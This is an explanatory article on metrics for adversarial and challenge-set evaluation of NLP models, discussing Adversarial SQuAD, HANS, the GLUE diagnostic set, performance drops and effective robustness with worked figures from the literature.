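# Evaluation metrics for adversarial and challenge-set testing of NLP models

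## What adversarial and challenge-set tests are, and what their scores are for

Adversarial and challenge-set tests evaluate natural language processing (NLP) systems, the programs that classify, translate or answer questions about text, on inputs chosen or altered to be hard. Researchers use them alongside ordinary test sets, which contain examples from the same source as the training data that developers set aside before training. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) called measuring average error on an ordinary test set the standard paradigm. They repeated a common criticism of it, that a model can do well by learning patterns that happen to work on most examples while missing the harder phenomena.

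A hard test needs a score too, and the obvious candidate is the task metric, the score that people normally use for the task. Three of these recur in the literature:

- Accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly has an accuracy of 90%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system returned is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it returned). In question answering the units are words: if the right answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.
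- BLEU measures how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. One French output in Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, shares seven of its ten words with the reference, and its BLEU score works out at about 0.54 out of 1 (ignoring punctuation).

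A sentiment test might include this invented film review, "Moreau's new film is a delight." Its gold label, the answer the evaluator takes as correct, is "positive". In *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) describe two edits with predictable effects on an item like this. Inserting "not" should flip a sentiment classifier's answer, and swapping one name for another should not change it. If a classifier labels the review negative after "Okafor" replaces "Moreau", the edited sentence is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered or written to make a model err, but that a competent reader would still answer correctly.

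The condition about the reader matters more for text than for images, because one new word may reverse a sentence's meaning, while a slight change to an image's pixels can be invisible. Jia and Liang therefore required that a human still judge the assumed answer correct after any alteration, and that the new item stay close to the original.

A challenge set is a test set built to probe chosen phenomena or weaknesses instead of sampling typical inputs. Many challenge sets use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, includes a diagnostic set of such pairs. One has the premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis "I have never seen a hummingbird".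 The label is neutral because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the label becomes entailment. The two sentences use nearly the same words, so a model has to work out the double negation.

Researchers use the term "challenge set" differently. Mille and colleagues apply it to selected subsets of an existing test set, to transformed inputs and to newly collected data from a different time or domain. *ACES* (2022), a collection of challenge sets for translation metrics, distinguishes work on challenge sets from work on "adversarial datasets", which perturb a standard test set to fool a model. In practice, a set can belong to both categories.

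### From test suites to adversarial examples

Researchers were building challenge sets, then called test suites, by the 1980s. *ACES* credits King and Falkedal with the earliest in 1990, though a Hewlett-Packard suite for English dates from 1987. The most systematic early effort was a project with European Commission funding that produced about 5,000 short test items each for English, French and German. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues reported on it in 1996 in *TSNLP*. They wrote that corpora of real text have the advantage of reflecting naturally occurring data, while suites offer systematic coverage, control over the data, exhaustiveness and "negative data", meaning ungrammatical sentences. The team made these by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words in grammatical sentences, so that "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw".

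According to *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007), evaluators reported the percentage of items that a system covered, separately for grammatical and ungrammatical items. This makes sense because a parser that accepts every string of words would score perfectly on the grammatical items. Users learned more about a system's specific strengths and weaknesses than about its overall quality. For example, when the aerospace company Aerospatiale ran a commercial French grammar checker on the items, it learned that the checker handled agreement well, did not master complementation (which complements a verb or adjective takes), and failed to fully analyse 19% of the items.

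Then the method went out of fashion for a couple of decades. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) speculate that the cause was large-scale quantitative evaluation of statistical systems. The revival had at least one precursor, *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, in which Smith (2012) proposed a contest where one researcher or program corrupts a real sentence and another has to tell the real one from the fake. He was unhappy with the gold labels of ordinary test sets because a model that matches them has reproduced what particular annotators, with particular training, would write on particular data. He thought stronger conclusions about the model's quality might be too bold.

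Strong interest in these tests returned around 2017. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of each Wikipedia paragraph in a reading-comprehension test. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence was about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered "John Elway" changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In the same year, Isabelle and colleagues wrote 108 English sentences, each with a construction that French handles differently, and asked native French speakers whether each system had translated the construction correctly.

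### Why a challenge set does not estimate average performance

Suppose a share *p*ₖ of the inputs a system will receive contains phenomenon *k*, and the system gets a share *a*ₖ of those inputs right. If every input contains exactly one phenomenon, the system's expected accuracy is the sum of *p*ₖ × *a*ₖ over all phenomena. An ordinary test set approximates the weights *p*ₖ because its examples are sampled from such inputs, while the people who build a challenge set choose the weights themselves.

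A hypothetical model is right on 95% of plain sentences and 40% of sentences with a double negation, and double negations appear in 1% of sentences in real text. Its average accuracy on real text is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 40, or about 94.5%. On a challenge set in which half the sentences have double negations, the same model scores 67.5%. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates how accurate the model will be on typical text.

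Weighting challenge-set scores by how often each phenomenon occurs in natural text would only partly restore the natural distribution. Lehmann and colleagues listed tools for relating their items to corpora, to determine frequency and relevance, as future work. Even if the frequencies were known, a hand-written double negation may be harder or cleaner than the ones people produce. Such weighting is impossible for natural language inference because, as Wang and colleagues note, the task has no natural input distribution. They do not expect results on their diagnostic set to reflect overall performance, and they advise readers to use it to compare models but not categories of phenomena. Isabelle and colleagues likewise believe that predicting performance on new text still requires a random sample of real text.

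Ordinary test sets also have a narrower scope than their users sometimes assume, because they estimate a model's average performance only on data from their own source. Mille and colleagues found that such sets overestimate how well text-generation models do on realistic inputs about new topics.

### The usual metric or another one

Belinkov and Glass observe that evaluators typically score systems on challenge sets with either the metric they already use for the system or a proxy, such as whether a translation model gives a correct translation a higher probability than a corrupted one. Automatic metrics are easy to run at scale but can miss things, so a few groups, including Isabelle and colleagues, had people judge the outputs.

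This division doesn't fit every case. Wang and colleagues used accuracy for their main inference tasks, but for the diagnostic set they switched to R₃, a three-class version of a correlation coefficient that suits unbalanced labels. In that set, 42% of the labels are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so a model that always answered "entailment" would get 42% accuracy. R₃ is a different metric from accuracy, but it still scores the model's ordinary answers, so "proxy" hardly fits.

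Belinkov and Glass also warn that it is hard to judge a model by such a score, because whether a system should be expected to do well on specially chosen cases depends on the evaluator's goals. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make a related point about machine learning in general. They list three common reasons for testing robustness, which are to defend against a real attacker, to measure worst-case robustness, and to measure progress towards human-level ability, and argue that the evaluation method should depend on the reason. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who cannot see inside the model needs a different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision.

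Human performance on the same items is one guide to what scores to expect. Six NLP researchers who labelled a sample of the GLUE diagnostic set averaged 0.80 on R₃, far above any baseline model. In Jia and Liang's experiment, human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the models' scores fell considerably more.

### Four claims a score may have to support

A result such as "the model scored 36% on the hard set" can support quite different claims, and a measure that suits one claim may be useless for another.

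| Claim at issue | Family of measures | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much performance the model loses | Drop: ordinary score minus hard score, or that difference divided by the ordinary score | The same metric on both sets, preferably on matched items |
| Which system is better | Difference or ranking between systems | The same items for all systems, hard enough to separate them |
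| Whether a particular ability is present | Pass rate on items for that ability | Items that a model cannot pass by another route |
| How bad the worst case is | Accuracy under attack, attack success rate, worst score in a group of related inputs | An active search for failures, with stated limits on the attacker |

Measuring how much performance a model has lost requires two comparable scores. Jia and Liang measured F1 on the same questions with and without the extra sentence. A challenge set written from scratch has no easier version to provide the second score. Google's translation system passed 68% of the 108 sentences in Isabelle and colleagues' challenge set, but we can't calculate a loss from that score alone.

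When comparing systems, the absolute level of the scores can be arbitrary as long as all systems face the same items, but the ranking may depend on which items are used. Of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, the leader on the original questions scored 81.1 there and 39.4 with distracting sentences, while the seventh-placed model fell from 78.5 to 46.6 and ranked first on the altered questions. Isabelle and colleagues found a similar mismatch between BLEU on ordinary text and scores on their challenge set. Two older phrase-based systems differed by 2.3 BLEU points but by only 1 percentage point on the challenge set, while a neural system beat the better of them by only 0.4 BLEU but by 21 points on the challenge set.

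The items must also be neither too hard nor too easy to show differences between systems. Smith remarked that if the corruptions in his contest were trivial, such as a straight copy of the sentence, every competitor would score 50%, and if they were clumsy, everyone would do very well. Machine translation has had the second problem. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that on the 2024 test set of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign, human annotators almost always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, calls that set nearly solved for high-resource languages and much easier than the 2026 set. It bases this on one system's error rates on both sets, though the two evaluations were months apart and used somewhat different annotators.

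WMT's organisers responded by making the main test harder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a model to predict which source documents would be difficult and kept those. This helps with ranking systems, but it makes the average score less representative of ordinary text, because the main test has become something of a challenge set. They filtered only news, speech and social-media texts because they didn't have enough material in the other domains. The unfiltered literary texts turned out to be the easiest to translate, which may be partly because they weren't selected for difficulty.

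To show that a model has or lacks an ability, an evaluator has to rule out other explanations for a pass or a failure. Isabelle and colleagues used almost only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, so that a failure would point to the grammar rather than to rare vocabulary. For each sentence, they asked the judges one yes-or-no question, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. The French output with a BLEU score of 0.54 passes on that question. A bad translation can also pass if its faults lie elsewhere. The team accepted this and tried to limit it by using short sentences. Wang and colleagues checked for shortcuts by training classifiers on only the hypothesis of each inference pair. These classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, near chance for three labels. If they had done well, a high score on the set would have been weak evidence of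 inference.

Worst-case claims need a search, because sampling will not find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic: if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. What one would like to know is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\ \text{close to}\ x} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

the average, over inputs *x* with correct answers *y*, of the largest loss *L* that any permitted alteration *x′* can cause in the model *f*. Computing that maximum exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators run attacks and report either accuracy under attack (the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right) or the attack success rate, which for classifiers is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. A successful attack on valid inputs shows that the worst case is at least this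 bad. A failed one leaves the matter open. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) draws the consequence that a score against a fixed adversary is relevant only so far as one would expect that adversary to find adversarial examples where they exist, and its experiments with better-adapted attacks brought accuracy down dramatically.

Jia and Liang's results for one model, BiDAF, show how much the score depends on what the adversary can do. Its F1 was 75.5 on the original questions and 45.7 with one randomly chosen distracting sentence. When the adversary could try up to five candidate sentences and keep the most damaging, F1 fell to 34.3. When the adversary could assemble any ten words, grammatical or not, by querying the model repeatedly, it fell to 4.8. Nobody checked that those ten words left the correct answer intact, although in practice they were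 gibberish. None of these figures means much as a worst case without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues' term for a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

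## Reusing the task metric: scores and drops

Keeping the task metric for a hard test has several advantages. The gold labels and the scale stay the same, so an evaluator can subtract the new score from the ordinary one. The scoring program already exists. There is also no new definition to dispute, since a reader who accepts F1 as a measure of question answering on ordinary paragraphs has little reason to reject it when a sentence is added to them.

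The definitions in Jia and Liang show how little has to change. For a model *f*, their ordinary score and their adversarial score amount to

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p,q,a)} v\big(f(p,q),a\big),\qquad \mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p,q,a)} v\big(f(p',q),a\big),$$

where *p* is a paragraph, *q* a question about it, *a* the right answer, *N* the number of questions and *v* the F1 score of the model's answer. The altered paragraph *p′* is *p* with a distracting sentence at the end. Nothing else differs between the two formulas, so if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between its scores comes from the added sentence.

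### Adversarial SQuAD

The questions come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions and produced the distracting sentences with a procedure called AddSent:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
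2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

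AddSent keeps the surviving version that lowers the model's score the most, while a simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one at random. The sixteen models averaged an F1 of 46.6 with AddOneSent, about 10 points higher than with AddSent.

Human readers lost 13.1 F1 points under AddSent but only 3.4 under AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to AddSent keeping the worst of up to five readings, since people sometimes slip even on an easy paragraph. If a reader has a 3% chance of an unrelated slip each time, the chance of at least one in five readings is 14%. The same would happen to a model whose answers vary from run to run, so the AddOneSent figures are the fairer comparison between people and models.

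### Hard-set score, absolute drop and relative drop

Write *s*ₒ for a system's ordinary score and *s*ₕ for its score on the hard set. An evaluator can report *s*ₕ by itself, or either form of the drop, which in symbols are:

$$\text{absolute drop}=s_o-s_h,\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{s_o-s_h}{s_o}.$$

Another name for the relative drop is the performance drop rate. The two drops can disagree about which system is more fragile, as with these invented accuracies:

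| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 90 | 60 |
| Hard-set score | 70 | 45 |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 22% | 25% |

System B loses fewer points, but it also started from a lower score. The absolute drop is the number of extra failures per hundred inputs, which matters to someone who has to deal with the failures. The relative drop is the net loss as a share of the system's original score, which is useful for comparing systems that start from different levels. For someone who needs a system for inputs like those in the hard set, A is the better choice because its hard-set score is higher.

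Counting errors instead of correct answers changes the comparison again. A's error rate triples, from 10% to 30%, while B's rises by 37.5%, from 40% to 55%. Both drops also treat zero as the floor. If the task has two equally common labels, guessing scores about 50, so B, at 45, has lost its whole advantage over guessing.

The same disagreement turns up in real results. The scores below are from Jia and Liang, and the drops follow from them by arithmetic.

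| Model | Original F1 | AddSent F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 51% |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 41% |
| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 62% |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 54% |

Logistic regression, the simple baseline, has the smallest absolute drop of all sixteen models, but it also has the lowest AddSent score, so the small drop doesn't make it the most robust. It ranks tenth by relative drop. The single Mnemonic Reader has both the highest AddSent score and the smallest relative drop, so the case for its robustness doesn't depend on which of those two measures is used.

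A later comparison on the same data had no such clear winner. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained version of the language model BERT got the best AddSent and AddOneSent scores, and attributes this largely to its high ordinary score. Another model, KAR, had the smallest gap between ordinary and adversarial scores. KAR uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, and AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet, so some of KAR's advantage may be specific to this test.

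### Effective robustness

Systems with better ordinary scores often do better on hard inputs too, and neither drop accounts for how much better they should be expected to do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the harder images, but it started ten points higher. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that would not simply reward ordinary accuracy.

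Their solution was to plot many baseline models, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the harder set on the other, and to fit a line. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its actual hard-set score and the score that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f)=s_h(f)-\beta\big(s_o(f)\big).$$

Here β is the prediction from the baseline models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on the hard set than its ordinary score would suggest. The line is straight only after a change of scale, which Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write out as

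$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The logit turns an accuracy into the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, expit turns it back, and *w* and *b* come from the fit. A straight line fitted to the raw accuracies would eventually predict impossible scores, below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the fit for some hard set gives *w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 3, so the line predicts that the hard set divides the odds of a right answer by three. System A has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The line predicts odds of 3 to 1 on the hard set, or 75%. A scored 70%, so its effective robustness is −5 points. System B has an ordinary accuracy of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so the line predicts 0.5 to 1, or 33%. B scored 45%, so its effective robustness is about +12 points. B is more robust by this measure, although A still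 gets more of the hard items right.

The method is useful only if ordinary scores predict hard-set scores, and for many image datasets they do so very well. Taori and colleagues fitted the line to 78 standard models and got a rounded *r*² (the share of variance that the line accounts for) of 1.00 on a re-collected version of the image benchmark ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found values of 0.99 or higher on several pairs of datasets. Changing the training time, the amount of training data or the model's settings moved a model along the line but not above it. If a new training method raises a hard-set score by only as much as the line predicts, the model is better but not more robust. Taori and colleagues found that this explained many apparent gains in robustness.

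Effective robustness has the opposite weakness too, because a method can raise it while making the model worse on both sets. So Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the modified model's hard-set score minus the original model's. (Despite its name, this is unrelated to the relative drop.) On one dataset of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, models trained on adversarial images averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They held up better than other models of the same ordinary accuracy, but a user would have been better off with the unmodified models, which scored higher on average.

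Language researchers face the same trade-off. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect a language model by removing the strongest direction of variation from its internal representation of each sentence. When they removed more directions, accuracy before any attack fell sharply, so they settled on one. Reporting only the drop in accuracy under attack could have hidden this loss.

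### The choice of baselines in question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied effective robustness to question answering in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the ordinary test and 15 other datasets as the harder tests, including questions about Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles. Their baselines were fully fine-tuned models, which are pre-trained language models whose parameters were all trained further on SQuAD. The hard-set score was the average F1 over the 15 datasets.

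Most models performed worse on the other datasets, but how much worse the fine-tuned models did depended largely on their SQuAD score. Neither architecture nor size made a clear difference to effective robustness. Two training methods that other researchers had designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference either.

The models above the line were mostly those with little or no training on SQuAD. Some answered with no examples ("zero-shot"), some were given a few examples in the prompt ("in-context learning"), and others were trained on a small number of examples in prompt form. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of training examples for some GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

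One explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model too specialised. The choice of ordinary test set may also play a part, as a result from image classification suggests. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when a YFCC test replaced it, even though the models and the hard set were the same. Each group looked robust when the ordinary test was unfamiliar to it, because its low score on that test led to a low predicted score on the hard set, which was easier to exceed. A zero-shot model tested on SQuAD is in a similar position because, unlike the fine-tuned models, it has never trained on SQuAD.

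Shi and colleagues propose predicting the hard-set score from scores on two ordinary test sets, one for each source of training data, which means fitting a plane instead of a line. In one experiment with 148 models, this reduced the apparent advantage of the ImageNet group from 3.9 points to 0.6. The method is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model trained on data from many sources, because each source would need its own test set and the fit would need more models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also found no clear common line across image models with very different training data, and stresses the need for a well-chosen baseline.

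Effective robustness depends on the baseline models as much as on the test set. A different set of baselines might have given a flatter line that predicted 67% for System A and 50% for System B. A would then have been 3 points above the line and B 5 points below it. An effective robustness figure therefore means little without a list of the baselines.

Sometimes there is no usable line. On images of tumour tissue from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse elsewhere. Selecting test items by one model's mistakes bends the line. On images that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified, Taori and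 colleagues found that all weaker models scored near chance, while scores rose steeply among stronger models.

That is a warning for adversarial tests of language models, which Awadalla and colleagues deliberately left out. The sixteen pairs of scores in Jia and Liang give some idea of how well a line would fit such tests. A straight line through the untransformed scores has an *r*² of about 0.43, which drops to about 0.17 without the logistic regression baseline. The weak fit is not surprising, since there are only sixteen models and fifteen of them lie within 12 points of one another on the original questions. Still, predictions from such a line would be too imprecise to support claims about a difference of a few points. It is safer for a small adversarial study to report the two raw scores and a drop.

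### Ordinary and challenge-set scores across 101 data splits

Drops can also be used to judge the tests themselves, since a hard set on which good models show no drop is no longer hard for them. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, applied this idea to tests that other researchers were using. They reviewed 177 publications from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 splits, each pairing a training dataset with a test set. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), usually three times each with different random seeds. The study also includes attacks and contrast consistency, the share of groups of near-identical items in which a model gets every item right.

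For out-of-domain tests, where the test data comes from a different source than the training data, Gupta and colleagues looked for splits where at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test set and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-domain set. They found fourteen. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5, trained on short film-review excerpts, scored 96.0% on other excerpts from the same source and 97.5% on Yelp reviews. When trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, the same model scored 91.5% on MNLI and 90.2% on SNLI, an older inference dataset. Gupta and colleagues conclude that further work with these splits is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

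The condition is lenient because only one of 19 models has to meet it. One success shows that the gap can be closed, but a particular model may still have one. Equal averages can also hide the fact that a model does well on one answer and badly on another. Many splits failed the test, including almost all those for checking claims and recognising paraphrases. No reading-comprehension model had both an F1 above 90 and a similar score on out-of-domain data.

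On challenge sets the results varied much more. Gupta and colleagues considered only models that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test, on the grounds that these were candidates for actual use. They reported the best score that any such model reached on each challenge set, and the gap between that and its ordinary score:

| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, third round | Natural language inference | 49.6 | 42.5 |
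| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase identification | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| HANS, constituent items | Natural language inference | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| AddSent | Reading comprehension | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| IMDB contrast set, altered reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| HANS, lexical-overlap items | Natural language inference | 98.9 | −6.8 |

These figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because each row shows only the model that did best on that challenge set. The negative drop in the last row means the model did better on the challenge items than on the ordinary ones. That can happen because the two sets contain different items, unlike the original and altered questions in Adversarial SQuAD. When the sets are unmatched, the drop reflects both the chosen phenomenon and every other difference between them.

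Another result from Gupta and colleagues shows why a drop should be reported with the ordinary score. When they trained the large T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, its ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%, below their own threshold. They still judged it more robust on several challenge sets because its gaps were smaller. The better data may well have helped, but a lower starting score also makes a small gap easier to achieve, and we can't tell the two effects apart from the gap alone.

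The best F1 on AddSent was 46.6 in 2017, with a drop of about 32 points, and 84.1 six years later, with a drop of less than 10. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted 2,560 altered items derived from the same 1,000 questions, so many questions appear with several different distractors. Averaging over all the items is more lenient than the original rule, which kept only the worst result for each question.

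They also found that the released AddSent and AddOneSent files each contain the 1,000 original questions as well as the altered ones, and that at least one earlier paper had counted every question as adversarial. In the AddOneSent file, only 787 of the 1,787 questions are altered. A model that scores 90 on the originals and 60 on the altered questions would score about 77 on the whole file, so its drop would appear to be 13 points instead of 30.

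In the 2017 results, when no distracting sentence survived the crowdworkers' checks, Jia and Liang left the paragraph unchanged and still counted the question. About 213 of their 1,000 questions were therefore the same in both conditions and could not contribute to the drop. The average AddOneSent drop of 28.8 points over all questions corresponds to about 37 points on the roughly 787 questions that changed.

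Gupta and colleagues' scores cover moderately sized models as they stood in 2023, not the largest models of the time. A split that was still difficult for a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters may be easy for a later system. Anyone using one of the 101 splits today would have to rerun the ordinary and hard tests on current models to check that there is still a gap between the two scores.

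## What a reused task metric hides

Very different patterns of error can produce the same accuracy or F1. This may not matter much on an ordinary test set, where the evaluator often wants to know the average over typical inputs. But someone who runs a hard test usually also wants to know what goes wrong, which an average can hide.

### One-sided errors

HANS, one of the inference challenge sets in Gupta and colleagues' results, is a clear example. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to test whether models rely on three heuristics, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis resembles the premise in a certain way.

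| Heuristic | What the model assumes a premise entails | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

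Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, and all three often give the right answer. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", so a model that ignores word order will get that pair right. McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 pairs in the training data of MNLI, a large inference dataset, support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 are less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model could fail every such pair in a test set with the same mix and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

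HANS contains 30,000 of these pairs, half labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment". For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, so their answers have to be converted to two. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest score and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. They merged these labels because the distinction between them was often unclear. If the judge helped the actor, for instance, the actor may also have helped the judge, which fits "neutral", but the wording suggests otherwise, which fits "contradiction". They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction probabilities. A model that gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction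 answers "entailment" under the first rule and "non-entailment" under the second. The choice made little difference because the models almost always put more than half the probability on one label.

With equal numbers of each label, overall accuracy is

$$a=\tfrac12\,(a_E+a_N),$$

where *a*ₑ is the accuracy on entailment pairs and *a*ₙ the accuracy on non-entailment pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% of the first kind and 0% of the second, for an overall score of 50%. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, as does one that always answers "non-entailment".

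McCoy and colleagues tested four models. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was then a state-of-the-art model on MNLI. Each HANS figure below is the average of a model's results over the three heuristics.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
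| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the heuristics predict, though the last column alone could give the impression that they were guessing.

The problem also affects scores well above chance. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. A model with 100% on entailment and 52% on non-entailment would also score 76% overall, but it would get almost half the pairs where the heuristics fail wrong.

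A model's bias can even reverse with little change in its overall accuracy. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but withheld the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses. BERT's accuracy on those sentences fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had learned from the remaining passives to treat every passive premise as non-entailment. If so, its overall accuracy on passives was still about 50%, but its errors were now on the entailed cases instead of the non-entailed ones.

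### Averaging over phenomena

Accuracy on each label is still an average over different kinds of sentence. BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap was 16%. It was 39% on pairs with conjunctions (for example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists") and 0% on pairs where the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

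The range is even wider on the GLUE diagnostic set, which covers many more phenomena. Among models that met their 85% threshold for ordinary accuracy, Gupta and colleagues found that the best score for each part of the set ranged from 30.0% on the hardest to 95.0% on the easiest. Different models may have achieved these scores, so the range does not describe any single model. But none of these models got more than 30% right on the hardest part, and an average over the whole set could easily hide that.

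Their summary of HANS lists a best score of 98.9% for the whole dataset, but this cannot be an overall accuracy. It is the same as the best score for lexical overlap, which is one of three equally large parts. The best scores on the other two parts were 71.2% and 70.3%, so no model could have averaged more than about 80% across all three.

### Breaking the score down

An evaluator can largely avoid the problems of one-sided errors and averaging over phenomena while still using accuracy, by computing it separately for each label and phenomenon. McCoy and colleagues exposed the models' bias this way, reporting accuracy for six groups of pairs (three heuristics times two labels) and then for each of the thirty templates. The breakdown also showed differences between models. On non-entailment pairs, BERT scored well above SPINN for lexical overlap (16% to 2%) but slightly below it for subsequences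 (4% to 6%).

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about 61% were defined as measuring a composite of several abilities. It likewise recommends measuring each component separately, but allows that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

Scores have to be broken down by both label and phenomenon to catch both problems. The 71.2% on the constituent part of HANS is for one heuristic, but it combines both labels. If each label has the same number of examples, the score could mean about 71% on each, or 100% on entailment and only about 42% on non-entailment.

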